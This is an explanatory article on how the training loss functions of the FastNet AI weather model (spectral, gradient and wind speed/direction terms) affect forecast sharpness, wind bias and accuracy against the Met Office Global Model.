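The formula has no settings to tune, and its value is zero only when the forecast matches the true map exactly. It must treat each scale separately, because a model that had to match only the map's total power could make up for missing small waves by exaggerating the large ones.

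The new loss inevitably makes forecasts somewhat less accurate. In the example, moving from half-strength to full-strength waves raises squared error from 0.75 to 1, which increases RMSE at that wavenumber by about 15%. The increase over a whole map is much smaller, because small scales hold only a little of the total power. The new loss also doesn't make the small scales more predictable, so at a coherence of 0.5, much of the restored detail is plausible weather in the wrong place.

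### The test on GraphCast

Subich and colleagues tried the loss on a public version of GraphCast. They expected a short period of extra training to be enough, because a model's smoothing quickly adjusts to match its coherence. The extra training took 26 processor-days, compared with about a processor-year to train a model of similar size from scratch. They trained the model on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016 to 2021 and tested it on 2022.

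Subich and colleagues report that the model's effective resolution, the smallest scale at which its forecasts are realistic, improved from 1,250 kilometres to 160. Garg and colleagues call this a larger improvement than any change of model structure has achieved. The forecasts clearly became sharper, but the two figures use different definitions, so the eightfold ratio does not measure by how much. The 1,250-kilometre figure is based on a threshold of 25% loss of power. The retrained model lost so little power that this test did not produce a stable value, so Subich and colleagues based the 160-kilometre figure on the point where its longer forecasts begin to have too much power, at wavenumber 250.

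The extra training alone did not cause the sharpening. The forecasts stayed too smooth when Subich and colleagues repeated the same training schedule with squared error as the loss function, and again with the average size of the errors.

A model could produce a realistic spectrum without realistic weather by adding much the same fine texture to every map. To check for this, Subich and colleagues compared groups of nine forecasts that started 12 hours apart and predicted the same moment. Forecasts from different starting times should diverge as the weather does, but when an AI model is trained on MSE, its forecasts usually diverge too little. After retraining, the forecasts in each group spread out more while the error of their average hardly changed, which is good evidence that the new detail varies with the weather.

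The benefit to ensembles was smaller than it first appears. Subich and colleagues scored each group with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole set of forecasts with what happened and is lower for better forecasts. For geopotential at 500 hPa, seven and a half days ahead, the score fell from 162.5 to 153.3 with the MSH version. But the run with extra training on squared error reached 155.7, so nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from longer training. The run trained on the average size of the errors beat the MSH version for humidity at 700 hPa and west–east wind at 850 hPa at all three lead times listed, even though its forecasts were blurrier.

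The results for tropical cyclones are stronger. Over three months of the 2022 season, the original GraphCast made storms too weak, increasingly so at longer lead times. The retrained model kept them about as strong as they were in ECMWF's analyses, and the average error in their positions did not change. The analyses themselves were too weak compared with observations. They also underestimated strong winds at North American weather stations, where the strongest 2% of winter winds began at about 11.5 metres per second in the observations but at about 10 in the analyses. The retrained model reproduced the winds in the analyses well, including this shortfall.

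Precipitation was an exception, with worse scores at short lead times. Rain is patchy and never negative, so a sum of smooth waves describes it poorly. This would matter if a future version of FastNet forecast rain.

The Canadian group has since used this loss to fine-tune a new version of GEML, a Canadian weather model based on GraphCast. Leo Separovic, one of the four researchers, has presented the new version.

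### What FastNet's developers added

Dunstan and colleagues kept the formula but had to adapt it to FastNet's grid and variables. The software that splits a map into spherical harmonics needs a regular latitude–longitude grid, which FastNet does not use. So at every training step, the computer transfers the forecast and the ERA5 map to a regular 1° grid before calculating the loss. The weights for this transfer never change, so the developers calculated them in advance and reduced the transfer to a single matrix multiplication.

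They also added two sets of weights. For variable j, the loss is

s_j × w_j × β_j × Σ_k γ_k × (MSH loss at wavenumber k)

The rest of the calculation, including the factors s_j and w_j, is the same as for the baseline.

The new factor β_j balances the variables, whose spectra have very different shapes. The power of geopotential varies by more than six orders of magnitude between large and small scales, while that of specific humidity varies by only three. Without a correction, the loss gave too much weight to humidity and south–north winds and too little to temperature and geopotential. Dunstan and colleagues measured the MSH loss between pairs of ERA5 maps six hours apart, averaged it over a year for each variable, and divided each variable's loss by that average. A forecast of no change would therefore score about 1 for every variable before the other weights are applied.

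The factor γ_k gives extra weight to small scales:

γ_k = the larger of N × k^√3 and 1

N is a scaling factor that keeps the size of the loss steady. Large scales have so much more power than small ones that their errors dominate the sum, and the unweighted loss has little effect above about wavenumber 50. Dunstan and colleagues note that power falls roughly as k⁻³ at wavelengths between 5,000 and 1,000 kilometres. At that rate, power falls by a factor of 64 from wavenumber 10 to 40, while γ_k rises by a factor of 11 at most. The weighting therefore reduces the imbalance, but large weather systems still have the most influence.

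The preprint gives the exponent as √3, about 1.73, without explaining the choice. It is close to 5/3, the rate at which power falls at smaller scales, but Dunstan and colleagues do not make that connection. One attraction of the original loss was that it had nothing to tune, and FastNet's version loses that by adding these weights.

The developers introduced the MSH loss only after fine-tuning the model on squared error. They first made 36,525 adjustments to the model using single six-hour forecasts, about five passes through the training data. They then made 7,305 adjustments, about one pass, at each of four longer sequence lengths: two, four, eight and twelve steps. They made each adjustment a hundred times smaller for the longer sequences, so the single-step training probably did most of the sharpening.

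They arrived at this schedule by trial and error, as a compromise between reducing blur and keeping the rise in RMSE small. The size of FastNet's drop in accuracy, a few per cent, therefore depends partly on how gently they applied the new loss. Nobody has shown what would happen if a model trained on it from the beginning. Subich and colleagues left that test for later because of the computing it would require. They thought the model would have longer to learn fine detail, but that the smoothing that comes with squared error may make early training faster.

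### Results for 2022

Dunstan and colleagues compared two versions of the 1° FastNet over all of 2022, one fine-tuned on MSE alone and the other with the additional MSH stage. RMSE was a few per cent higher with the MSH loss. Both versions still beat the Global Model, although for geopotential at 500 hPa they overtook it only at a lead time of six days.

The MSH version's gain over the MSE version was in the power spectra. The two matched ERA5 equally well at large scales. Between wavenumbers 10 and 100 (wavelengths of about 4,000 to 400 kilometres), where the MSE version blurs, the MSH version kept much more of its power, and its spectrum changed less from 6 to 72 hours into the forecast.

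To put a number on the improvement, they used the logarithmic spectral error:

LSE = √(average over k of [log₁₀(forecast power) − log₁₀(true power)]²)

Because this measure uses logarithms, it depends on the ratio of forecast power to true power. A forecast with half or twice the true power has an error of 0.3 at any wavenumber, so small scales count as much as large ones. The MSH version had a clearly lower error on this measure.

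However, the spectral error can look better than it should, because both versions of FastNet have a false rise in power near wavenumber 100, most obviously in geopotential. If blurring removed half the power at that wavenumber and the false rise added the same amount back, the error there would be zero, even though half the power would come from a pattern that does not exist in the atmosphere. The MSH loss did not reduce the false rise. Dunstan and colleagues trace it to the spacing of FastNet's internal mesh and remove most of it with a different change to the training.

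Something like this happened in the tests, where the false rise grew with lead time. For temperature at 850 hPa and humidity at 700 hPa, the spectral error fell as the forecasts went further ahead, when it would normally be expected to grow. Dunstan and colleagues therefore recalculated the error using only wavenumbers up to 50. In this more reliable comparison, the MSE forecasts became gradually worse with lead time, as expected, and the MSH forecasts were still much better. Neither version of the measure accounts for position, so a forecast with every storm in the wrong place could still get a perfect score.

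### Detail in the right place

The MSH loss accounts for position through the coherence, but it uses waves that extend around the whole globe. If a forecast is too smooth over one mountain range, the missing power is counted in a total for the entire map, so the resulting training signal is spread over a wide area.

FastNet's developers have since tried to correct this in an experimental model that covers the United Kingdom with grid points 1.5 kilometres apart. In *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models*, Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026) replaced the long waves with wavelets, short ripples that each cover a small area. They applied the same formula, with its amplitude and alignment errors, to the wavelets at each scale and orientation. They then blurred a temperature map and looked at where each loss would make corrections. The loss based on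 ordinary waves spread corrections over much of the map, while the wavelet loss concentrated them where the blurring had removed detail, for example over the Scottish Highlands.

In forecasts for 2023, the wavelet version had a more realistic spectrum and generally lower errors than a version trained with ordinary waves. Its RMSE against readings from 114 British weather stations was close to that of a model trained on MSE, though usually slightly higher. Chappell and colleagues conclude that wavelets reduce but do not eliminate the trade-off between sharpness and accuracy. All their models still forecast too little of the heaviest rain.

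The comparison probably favours the wavelets, because the models were not trained equally. The wavelet model used its loss from the start, for both global and regional forecasts. The model with ordinary waves used squared error for the whole globe and switched to the new loss only for the UK. The experiment also gives little evidence about the 1° FastNet, since it did not compare wavelets with the MSH loss on global forecasts.

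### Hurricane Ian

Ian was a category 5 hurricane that struck western Cuba and the southern United States in late September 2022. Dunstan and colleagues looked at forecasts for 18:00 UTC on 28 September, when the storm was near its peak and reaching the coast of south-western Florida.

The MSE version of FastNet predicted a smooth, broad storm with winds that were far too weak. The MSH version kept a recognisable hurricane structure at longer lead times, and its peak wind at 850 hPa was more accurate from about five days ahead. Central pressure did not improve in the same way, and both versions predicted it too high, probably because of the coarse grid.

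"More accurate" here means closer to ERA5 on the same coarse grid. The real hurricane was stronger than either. Ian is also only one storm, which Dunstan and colleagues chose as an illustration. The best evidence for a general effect on hurricanes is the three-month test of GraphCast, which used the original form of the loss on a much finer grid. Wind forecasts improved in the same way. Central pressures improved too, which fits the explanation that FastNet's grid had kept them from improving.

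### Pressure and wind together

The Met Office used two storms to support its claim of a better match between pressure and wind, but the preprint's main evidence comes from a broader sample. Dunstan and colleagues took the cases in 2022 where the ERA5 wind at 850 hPa was above 30 metres per second, the strongest 0.5% of the year, and examined the 72-hour forecast errors in wind and sea-level pressure together.

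The overall pattern was very similar for the two versions. Both were reasonably accurate for pressure and tended to make the wind too weak. The differences were in which combinations of errors occurred more often:

- With MSE, FastNet more often made the pressure too low and the wind too weak. Physically, these errors contradict each other.
- With the MSH loss, it more often made the pressure too high and the wind too weak. That describes a storm that is too mild but makes physical sense.

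Dunstan and colleagues call these differences subtle but important. The MSH loss produces them indirectly, because it scores each variable separately and has no term that connects pressure with wind. They probably arise because restoring the right amount of variation to each field brings the fields closer to their natural relationship.

Misplaced storms could also explain the MSE errors if the forecast is compared with reality point by point. Where the calm centre of a forecast storm lies over a place that actually had the strongest winds, the forecast pressure is too low and the wind too weak, even if the storm itself is physically consistent. Measuring each storm relative to its own centre would distinguish between the two explanations.

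The MSH version also predicted strong winds more often, and Dunstan and colleagues saw signs that it overestimates some of them. The sample probably understates this problem because it includes only cases where the wind exceeded 30 metres per second, so it omits every case where FastNet predicted such a wind and it did not come. Omitting those cases also makes the winds in almost any imperfect forecast look too slow on average. Forecasters who issue wind warnings would need to know how many of the extra strong winds are false alarms.

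## How were false patterns and slow winds corrected?

The MSH loss sharpened FastNet's forecasts, but the false rise in power near wavenumber 100 remained and most strong winds were still too slow. Dunstan and colleagues made two more changes to the loss function to address these faults. One adds a score for each field's gradients, which are how steeply the field changes from place to place. The other scores wind speed separately from wind direction. They tested each change on its own before combining all three.

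### A honeycomb in the forecasts

On a map, the false power appears as the honeycomb texture in winds calculated from FastNet's geopotential. Dunstan and colleagues found that the honeycomb's cells matched the positions of the mesh points. The texture was already visible in one-day forecasts and became clearer at longer lead times. The contours of sea-level pressure also became unrealistically sharp and noisy.

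The size of the pattern is also consistent with the mesh spacing. A row of points can represent a wave only if there are at least two points per wavelength. FastNet's mesh points are about 220 kilometres apart, so the shortest wave they can represent is about 440 kilometres long, or roughly wavenumber 90. The false power appears close to that limit.

A likely cause of FastNet's false pattern is aliasing, the effect that makes a wheel on film seem to turn slowly backwards when the camera takes too few frames per second. On a mesh that is too coarse for a short wave, the values at the mesh points look like those of a different, longer wave. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026), which describes an AI weather model called Mosaic, reports that such errors return as false small-scale power when a model converts its data back to the finer grid. In one Mosaic experiment, compressing the data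 onto a coarser mesh raised the average error by 3.9%. Mosaic, like FastNet, stores many numbers at each mesh point, so doing this does not by itself prevent the problem. Dunstan and colleagues do not say how FastNet's mesh produces its pattern.

Other models have similar faults. *Building Machine Learning Limited Area Models* (2025) reports that the layout of the graph left patterns in a Danish model's maps of average error. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) found hexagons in individual forecasts from Google's operational model, most severely in precipitation and in forecasts for weather stations. They attribute the hexagons to training that scored each place separately, so a model could score well even if its forecasts for neighbouring places did not fit together realistically. WeatherNext 3 produces 64 forecasts at a time, and the hexagons are fainter in their median.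 FastNet produces a single forecast, so its users cannot take a median to reduce the pattern.

### Why calculated winds reveal it

The wind that Dunstan and colleagues calculated is the geostrophic wind, an idealised wind in which two influences on the air balance exactly. Differences in pressure push air towards low pressure, while the Earth's rotation turns moving air to the right in the northern hemisphere and to the left in the southern. When the two balance, the wind blows along the contours of geopotential. Its components are

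west–east wind = −(1/f) × (increase in geopotential per metre northwards)

south–north wind = (1/f) × (increase in geopotential per metre eastwards)

The factor f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation and equals 2Ω sin(latitude), where Ω is the rotation rate, 7.292 × 10⁻⁵ radians per second. The formula does not work at the equator because f is zero there. It also ignores friction and the extra force on air that follows a curved path around a storm.

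The geostrophic wind is a useful test of FastNet's forecasts because it depends only on the slopes of the geopotential field, and small ripples are more pronounced in the slopes than in the field itself. It isn't needed to forecast wind speed, since FastNet predicts the actual wind directly.

Suppose a false ripple raises and lowers the 850 hPa surface by 3 metres. The ripple would be hard to see on a map where heights differ by hundreds of metres between a deep storm and an area of high pressure. If it is 400 kilometres long, its steepest slope is 2π × 3 ÷ 400,000. Multiplying this slope by gravity, 9.8, and dividing by f, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ at 50° north, gives a false wind of about 4 metres per second. The wind is too strong on one side of the ripple and too weak on the other. A ripple of the same height but 4,000 kilometres long would change the wind by only 0.4 metres per second.

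Meteorologists often work with gradients. For example, they locate fronts from steep changes in temperature and measure a storm's rotation from changes in wind over short distances. A model with a very low RMSE for temperature and wind could still give poor results in these calculations.

### Adding gradients to the loss

The remedy is to include gradients in the training score. At each training step, the computer calculates the west–east and south–north gradients of the forecast fields and of the matching ERA5 fields. It then adds the errors in the gradients to the loss:

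loss = error in the fields + error in west–east gradients + error in south–north gradients

FastNet still predicts the same 72 numbers at each grid point, and the gradients exist only for scoring.

Measuring gradient errors can distinguish between forecasts that have the same mean squared error. Suppose one forecast of temperatures along a row of points is 1 °C too warm at every point. Another is 1 °C too warm at two points, 1 °C too cold at the next two, and so on. Both have a mean squared error of 1. The gradient at each point can be estimated as half the difference between the values on either side. The first forecast's gradient is then correct everywhere, while the second's is wrong by 1 °C per grid interval at every point, which gives a mean squared gradient error of 1. The second forecast's error pattern repeats every four points, or about 416 kilometres on FastNet's grid, close to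 the scale of the honeycomb.

FastNet's version estimates gradients more accurately. For the west–east gradient, it combines several neighbouring points along the same line of latitude. Points in adjacent rows do not line up from north to south, so for the south–north gradient the developers found the nearest points in those rows and calculated how far north or south each one lies. They calculated all the weights in advance, so computing the gradients during training takes two matrix multiplications. They also rescaled the gradients to make their errors similar in size to those of the original fields, and gave each gradient the same weight as the field it came from.

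The gradient terms put much more weight on small scales during training. Taking a gradient multiplies each wave's amplitude by a factor proportional to its wavenumber, and squaring the error squares that factor. An error at wavenumber 100 counts 100 times as much in the gradient terms as an equal error at wavenumber 10. Dunstan and colleagues warn that this emphasis may work against some of the other weights in the loss.

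However, this emphasis still rewards blurring. The gradient of an average map is the average of the maps' gradients, so the smooth average forecast also has the lowest expected squared error in its gradients. A honeycomb, by contrast, appears in none of the possible outcomes, so removing it lowers every part of the loss. Gradient terms with squared error can therefore suppress false patterns, but FastNet still needs the MSH loss to keep real detail.

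### Why the gradients had to be there from the start

Dunstan and colleagues introduced the MSH loss only after ordinary training, but they used the gradient terms from the start of pre-training. This was practical because the terms had almost no effect on training speed. On the 1° grid, the terms increased memory use by an average of 0.6% with MSE, for sequences of up to six steps, and by 1.2% with the MSH loss.

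They also tried adding the terms only during fine-tuning. RMSE quickly worsened, while the honeycomb began to fade only after further training about 30% as long as pre-training, which would be about 45 passes through the data given the baseline's 150. One plausible reason is that FastNet learns early how to move information between the grid and the mesh, and the small adjustments of fine-tuning would take a long time to change this part of the model.

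The gradient terms are less convenient for other developers than the MSH loss, which Subich and colleagues used to sharpen an existing GraphCast model with a short period of extra training. FastNet's results suggest that removing a mesh pattern requires retraining the model from scratch.

### Storm Ciarán as a test

Dunstan and colleagues used Storm Ciarán, which had already exposed weaknesses in AI forecasts, to show the effect of the gradient terms. The storm struck north-western Europe at the beginning of November 2023. Its central pressure fell by 34 hPa in 24 hours, and the lowest reading, 953 hPa, was a November record for England. A gust at Pointe du Raz in Brittany reached 57.5 metres per second, nearly 130 miles an hour. At least 16 people died across northern Europe.

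*Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues, 2024) examined how four early AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of Nvidia's FourCastNet) forecast Storm Ciarán. Their training data ended before 2023, so none had learned from the storm. The researchers started each model from the same ECMWF analysis and compared the results with physics-based forecasts.

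Two days ahead, the AI models predicted the storm's track well. Their lowest central pressures were between 951 and 955 hPa, compared with 954 in ECMWF's analysis. Their wind forecasts were much less accurate. At the storm's peak, the strongest wind ten metres above the surface was 34 metres per second in ECMWF's analysis and 30 in ERA5, but only 25 or 26 in the AI forecasts. ECMWF's physics-based forecast gave 36.

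Charlton-Perez and colleagues also examined forecasts from the physics-based system behind ERA5. These did not have the same slow bias, so the coarser training data did not explain the AI models' slow winds. The AI models also all failed to capture the sharp temperature contrast along the front that wrapped around the storm's centre. The strongest winds blew near this front.

The researchers then calculated geostrophic winds and a more accurate version that accounts for the curvature of the flow. The geopotential fields from all four AI models were unrealistically rough at the smallest scales, although only GraphCast uses a mesh like FastNet's. Smoothing the calculated winds gave plausible patterns. Charlton-Perez and colleagues could not conclude that the AI models had failed to reproduce the balance between pressure and wind, and thought the weak winds more likely came from errors in the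 slope and curvature of the geopotential contours.

Dunstan and colleagues mapped geostrophic winds at 850 hPa for midnight UTC on 2 November, around the storm's peak, from FastNet forecasts made one, three and five days ahead. The baseline maps all showed a honeycomb pattern. Adding gradients to the loss removed the pattern, even at five days, and made the pressure contours much smoother.

The power spectra for 2022 are better evidence than the smoother maps, which could also result from more blurring. In the spectra, the gradient terms almost completely removed the false rise near wavenumber 100 for most variables, including sea-level pressure, but left a small rise in geopotential. The improvement remained when the developers combined the gradient terms with the MSH loss.

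On their own, the gradient terms made the 2022 forecasts less accurate, with a higher RMSE than the baseline, though still a lower one than the Global Model. In the longer forecasts of Ciarán, the storm's centre was too far west, which Dunstan and colleagues present as an example of the double penalty raising RMSE. Ciarán can only illustrate this effect, because it happened in 2023 and did not contribute to the 2022 scores. One storm also cannot show whether the gradient terms tend to move storms west. The terms may instead have reduced accuracy by emphasising small scales, which leaves less of the training effort for large weather systems.

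The Met Office claimed better peak winds for both Ian and Ciarán, but of the two storms, the preprint has evidence about peak winds only for Ian. Its maps of Ciarán show the geostrophic wind, which is calculated from the geopotential field, rather than the wind FastNet predicted. The storm is also weaker on FastNet's 1° grid than in the 0.25° data that Charlton-Perez and colleagues used. The maps therefore cannot show whether FastNet would have closed the gap of four to nine metres per second that those researchers found in the earlier models.

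### Why squared error favours slow winds

Newer AI models still underestimate the strongest winds. *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts* (Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) tested ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, on two North Atlantic storms from 2025, Éowyn and Amy. AIFS predicted the storms' tracks well but smoothed the sharp gradients and made the strongest winds too weak. Training it to produce an ensemble reduced the problem but did not remove it.

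Blurring is part of the cause. Another part is the way models represent wind. FastNet predicts a west–east component, u, and a south–north component, v. Let s be the true wind speed, ŝ the forecast speed and θ the angle between the forecast and true directions. The squared errors in the two components add up to

ŝ² + s² − 2ŝs cos θ

For a given angle, this total is lowest when

ŝ = s × cos θ

The best speed therefore equals the true speed only if the direction is exactly right. A direction error of 30° favours a wind that is 13% too slow, because cos 30° is about 0.87. For a true wind of 20 metres per second, the figures are:

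| Direction error | Speed with the lowest squared error | Squared error at the true speed | Lowest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 19.7 m/s | 12.2 | 12.1 |
| 30° | 17.3 m/s | 107 | 100 |
| 60° | 10 m/s | 400 | 300 |

Small direction errors barely change the best wind speed to forecast, but large ones make it much lower. At 90°, the best forecast would be no wind. The formula has the same form as the squared error for a wave, with cos θ in place of the coherence, and weaker forecasts score better for the same reason.

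The direction error is unknown at forecast time, but uncertainty about direction has the same effect. Suppose that a wind of 20 metres per second is equally likely to blow 30° to the left or right of its expected direction. Averaging the components of the two possible winds gives a wind of 17.3 metres per second in the expected direction, because the sideways parts cancel. A model trained on squared error learns to predict this average. The effect should be strongest around fronts and storm centres, where the wind turns sharply over a short distance, so a small error in position causes a large error in direction.

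Dunstan and colleagues note that slower winds can also lower the RMSE of physics-based forecasts, but only an AI model learns from that score.

### Scoring speed and direction separately

FastNet still takes in and predicts the two components. The change is in the loss, where the computer converts them into a speed and a direction:

speed: s = √(u² + v²)

direction: (u ÷ s, v ÷ s)

The direction is an arrow of length 1. Compass bearings of 359° and 1° differ by 358 as numbers, although the directions are only 2° apart. Using an arrow avoids this problem and the sudden jumps that formulas for angles can introduce into training.

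Leaving out the scaling factors, the loss for the wind at each level becomes

5 × (ŝ − s)² + 2 × (1 − cos θ)

The squared difference between the two direction arrows is 2 × (1 − cos θ), which does not depend on the forecast speed, so forecasting a slower wind no longer reduces the penalty for a direction error. The change applies to the wind at ten metres and on all 13 pressure levels, which adds 14 speed terms to the loss.

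Dunstan and colleagues chose the factor of five to suit users' needs, arguing that errors in speed usually matter more than errors in direction when winds are damaging.

The new score also gives direction errors the same weight in light and strong winds, because it compares directions using unit arrows. If the speeds are right, squared error in the components penalises a 30° error in a gale of 30 metres per second 225 times as heavily as the same error in a breeze of 2 metres per second. Training with the new score therefore puts more weight on the direction of light winds, and less on the direction of gales, than training with squared error.

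### What happened to the winds

Six-hour forecasts of the ten-metre wind over 2022 fit this reasoning. The baseline predicted near-calm conditions far too often. With the new representation, the distribution of wind speeds shifted upwards, closer to ERA5's. Forecast winds were still too slow on average, but by less than before.

The directions of light winds also improved, but those of strong winds became worse than the baseline's. Dunstan and colleagues attribute the worse directions to giving speed more weight. The unit arrows probably contributed too, since they remove the extra weight that squared error gives to the direction of strong winds. The abstract's statement that the new representation "reduces directional bias" therefore does not hold for the strongest winds at this lead time.

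The strongest winds remained too rare in the forecasts. Dunstan and colleagues compared how often each wind speed occurred in the forecasts and in ERA5 over the whole year, which avoids the bias of a sample chosen for its strong winds. They suggest that a model reduces its total error most by improving its forecasts of light winds, which are much more common. Where a storm's path is uncertain, averaging over the possible paths would also lower the peak speeds, even if the wind direction is certain.

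At 72 hours, the new representation reduced relative errors in wind speed and direction at every level of the atmosphere. Dunstan and colleagues write that the improvement extends to the strongest winds, but their 72-hour plots group errors by height rather than wind speed, so they do not directly show whether the direction of gales was still worse than in the baseline. Combining all three changes to the loss improved the six-hour forecasts of both speed and direction, particularly for strong winds.

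A more recent model corrects the same bias without giving up the extra weight on the direction of strong winds. Shah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vernier*, refined North American forecasts from a 3-kilometre grid to a 100-metre one, using readings from weather stations. They wrote the squared error in the wind as

(ŝ − s)² + 2ŝs(1 − cos θ)

and replaced ŝs in the second part with s². The penalty for a wrong direction then depends on the true speed, which the model cannot change. A direction error in a gale still costs much more than one in a breeze.

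Shah and colleagues tested this change separately, at stations they had kept out of the training. With ordinary squared error, the winds were about 0.5 metres per second too slow on average. The new formula reduced this bias to about 0.03 and the average error in speed from 0.90 to 0.85 metres per second, but hardly changed the error in direction. This is good evidence that the link between speed and direction in squared error causes much of the average slow bias. That link does not explain all the errors in storms, because their model still underestimated strong winds.

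### A different use of gradients

Gradients can also help with extreme winds directly, if the loss uses them in another way. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Extreme Wind Prediction with Frequency-Informed Learning*, set out to stop squared error from weakening misplaced wind patterns. Their loss is

mean squared error + λ × |total squared gradient of the forecast − total squared gradient of the truth|

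where λ sets the strength of the penalty. FastNet's loss compares gradients point by point, while this one compares only their total strength over the region.

If a front is forecast one grid cell too far east, it incurs the double penalty in FastNet's gradient terms. Xu and colleagues' penalty is zero, because the forecast has the right total steepness. If the front is blurred instead, the total is too low and their penalty applies. Their loss therefore discourages blurring even when the model cannot predict the front's exact position. But it does little to prevent a honeycomb pattern, since false ripples could make up for steepness that the forecast lacks elsewhere.

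Xu and colleagues tested the penalty as part of a larger model that also included equations of fluid motion, using hourly regional winds from ERA5. In forecasts one hour ahead, removing the penalty raised overall RMSE by only 2% but raised their measure of error in areas of extreme wind by 41%. In a separate test on a simpler network, a λ of 0.02 worked best. At 0.15 or above, training became unstable and the model did not settle on a solution. They explain that the penalty contains no information about position, so too much of it can produce large fluctuations in the wrong places. Their longest forecasts looked only five hours ahead, less than a single FastNet step, whereas a global model would feed any such fluctuations back into itself dozens of times in a ten-day forecast.

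## Is FastNet as accurate as the physics-based model?

FastNet v1.1, which combines all three changes to the loss function, had a lower RMSE, the usual measure of error, than the physics-based Global Model in 2022 for most variables and lead times up to seven days. The exception was geopotential at 500 hPa, which the Global Model predicted better at shorter lead times. The design of the test also helped FastNet in some ways, and other AI models score better.

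### The three changes combined

FastNet's developers report accuracy as a relative difference:

relative skill = (Global Model RMSE − FastNet RMSE) ÷ Global Model RMSE

If the Global Model's temperature forecasts have an RMSE of 2.0 °C and FastNet's have an RMSE of 1.8 °C, the relative skill is 0.1, or a 10% improvement. A negative value means the Global Model was more accurate.

When Dunstan and colleagues combined the separate changes, the main benefits remained. Version 1.1 still suppressed the honeycomb pattern, and it forecast the speed and direction of strong winds better than the baseline did.

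The effect on RMSE is harder to explain. The MSH loss and the gradient terms each raised RMSE when tested separately, but the developers describe the combined model's error as "very similar" to that of a model trained on MSE. They do not say why the increase nearly disappears when the two changes are combined.

Dunstan and colleagues set out a hypothesis at the start of the preprint that may be part of the answer. After pre-training, many different settings of the model's internal numbers might give nearly the same squared error, and some might also give more realistic forecasts. Further training could then make the forecasts more realistic without making them less accurate. They also allowed that a trade-off might be unavoidable, in which case developers would have to choose what matters most for each use.

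Blurring a forecast tends to reduce its squared error. So if version 1.1 is sharper than the baseline but has the same RMSE, it must be more accurate in some other way, perhaps because it aligns its waves better or forecasts large weather systems better. Measuring its coherence at each scale would help to show which.

### "Without compromising accuracy"

In the Met Office's press release, Tom Dunstan said FastNet showed how training could improve forecasts of high-impact weather "without compromising accuracy". That is a fair description of version 1.1 if "very similar" is close enough. It does not fit the MSH loss, the only one of the three changes that the press release mentions, because that change alone raised RMSE by a few per cent. In October 2026, Chappell and colleagues, including Dunstan and several others from the FastNet team, wrote that fine-tuning a model on its spectrum commonly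 makes it less accurate point by point than training on MSE.

Sharper forecasts can still be more accurate when scored by neighbourhood. Chappell and colleagues also scored their experimental UK model this way, treating the grid points around each weather station as a small ensemble. The largest neighbourhood was 11 by 11 points on a 1.5-kilometre grid, so a forecast that placed a shower seven kilometres from where it fell still earned some credit. The version trained with wavelets generally scored better than the MSE version, most clearly for wind.

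The same happened with rain. For forecasts a day ahead, Chappell and colleagues compared the share of grid points in each neighbourhood that exceeded a given rainfall with the share that did so in reality. The wavelet version was better at almost every threshold and neighbourhood size, with the largest advantage for heavy rain. Chappell and colleagues caution that more realistic intensities would also improve the neighbourhood score, so a better score does not prove that the model forecast the right features in slightly the wrong places. Dunstan and colleagues did not score the global model by neighbourhood, so it is not known whether its sharper forecasts would show the same advantage.

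### Why geopotential is the exception

Dunstan and colleagues suspect that the low weight of geopotential in the training formula is the cause, but they left testing this for later work.

Geopotential at 500 hPa has a weight of only about 0.08. But sea-level pressure and the ten-metre winds have only slightly higher weights, 0.1 each, and FastNet beats the Global Model on those, so a low weight is unlikely to be the whole reason.

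Smoothing may be another reason. Most of the variation in geopotential is in patterns thousands of kilometres across, so blurring it does little to improve a model's score. In the UK model, Chappell and colleagues found that the coarsest component of the field accounted for more than 90% of its loss. Wind and humidity have much more small-scale variation, so a smooth AI forecast has a larger advantage over a sharp physics-based one on those variables. If this is right, blurring improves FastNet's scores least on geopotential. The argument is weaker for version 1.1, which blurs less.

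Neither explanation means AI models must do badly on geopotential. According to Dunstan and colleagues, an early version of ECMWF's AIFS was the first AI model to beat ECMWF's physics-based model on every variable.

### Version 1.0 and GraphCast

The earlier report by Daub and colleagues gives a wider comparison, using a version of FastNet trained on MSE alone. They scored six quantities: geopotential at 500 hPa, temperature at 850 hPa, temperature at two metres, sea-level pressure and the two components of the ten-metre wind. They compared the two models' forecasts every 12 hours up to seven days ahead, using Global Model forecasts that started at midnight and noon UTC every day of 2022.

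FastNet had a lower RMSE than the Global Model for nearly every combination of variable and lead time. The Global Model was better only on geopotential during the first four days. FastNet's advantage was generally largest at about 48 hours, close to the 42 hours covered by its longest training sequences. The finer, 0.25° version of FastNet also beat the Global Model.

Daub and colleagues describe the 1° version of FastNet as competitive with HRES, ECMWF's main physics-based forecast. It did not match GraphCast, which then had the best scores on WeatherBench 2, the standard set of tests they used. Most of the other AI models they discuss score between HRES and GraphCast.

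### Anomaly correlation

A forecast of 5 °C for Exeter in January and 17 °C in July will rarely be far wrong, but people could learn as much from long-term averages. Meteorologists therefore also use the anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC), which compares the forecast and actual departures from the long-term average for that place, day of the year and time of day.

ACC = Σ(forecast departure × actual departure) ÷ √(Σ forecast departure² × Σ actual departure²)

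For a global map, each point also has a weight for the area it represents. Suppose that the normal temperature in three cities is 10 °C:

| | Exeter | London | Aberdeen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 12 °C | 9 °C | 11 °C |
| Departure in the forecast | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Actual temperature | 13 °C | 9 °C | 10 °C |
| Actual departure | +3 | −1 | 0 |

The products of the departures add up to 6 + 1 + 0 = 7. The squares add up to 6 for the forecast and 10 for the actual weather, so the ACC is 7 ÷ √60, or about 0.90. A perfect match scores 1, a forecast with no relation to the actual departures scores 0, and one with every departure reversed scores −1. By a common rule of thumb, a forecast that scores below 0.6 is no longer useful for locating large weather systems.

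Halving every departure in the forecast would leave the ACC at 0.90, so a model cannot improve its score by weakening the whole pattern. It can still raise its score by removing only the small features that it puts in the wrong place, because they add to the squares under the root but not to the products. Blurring therefore affects ACC, but less than it affects RMSE.

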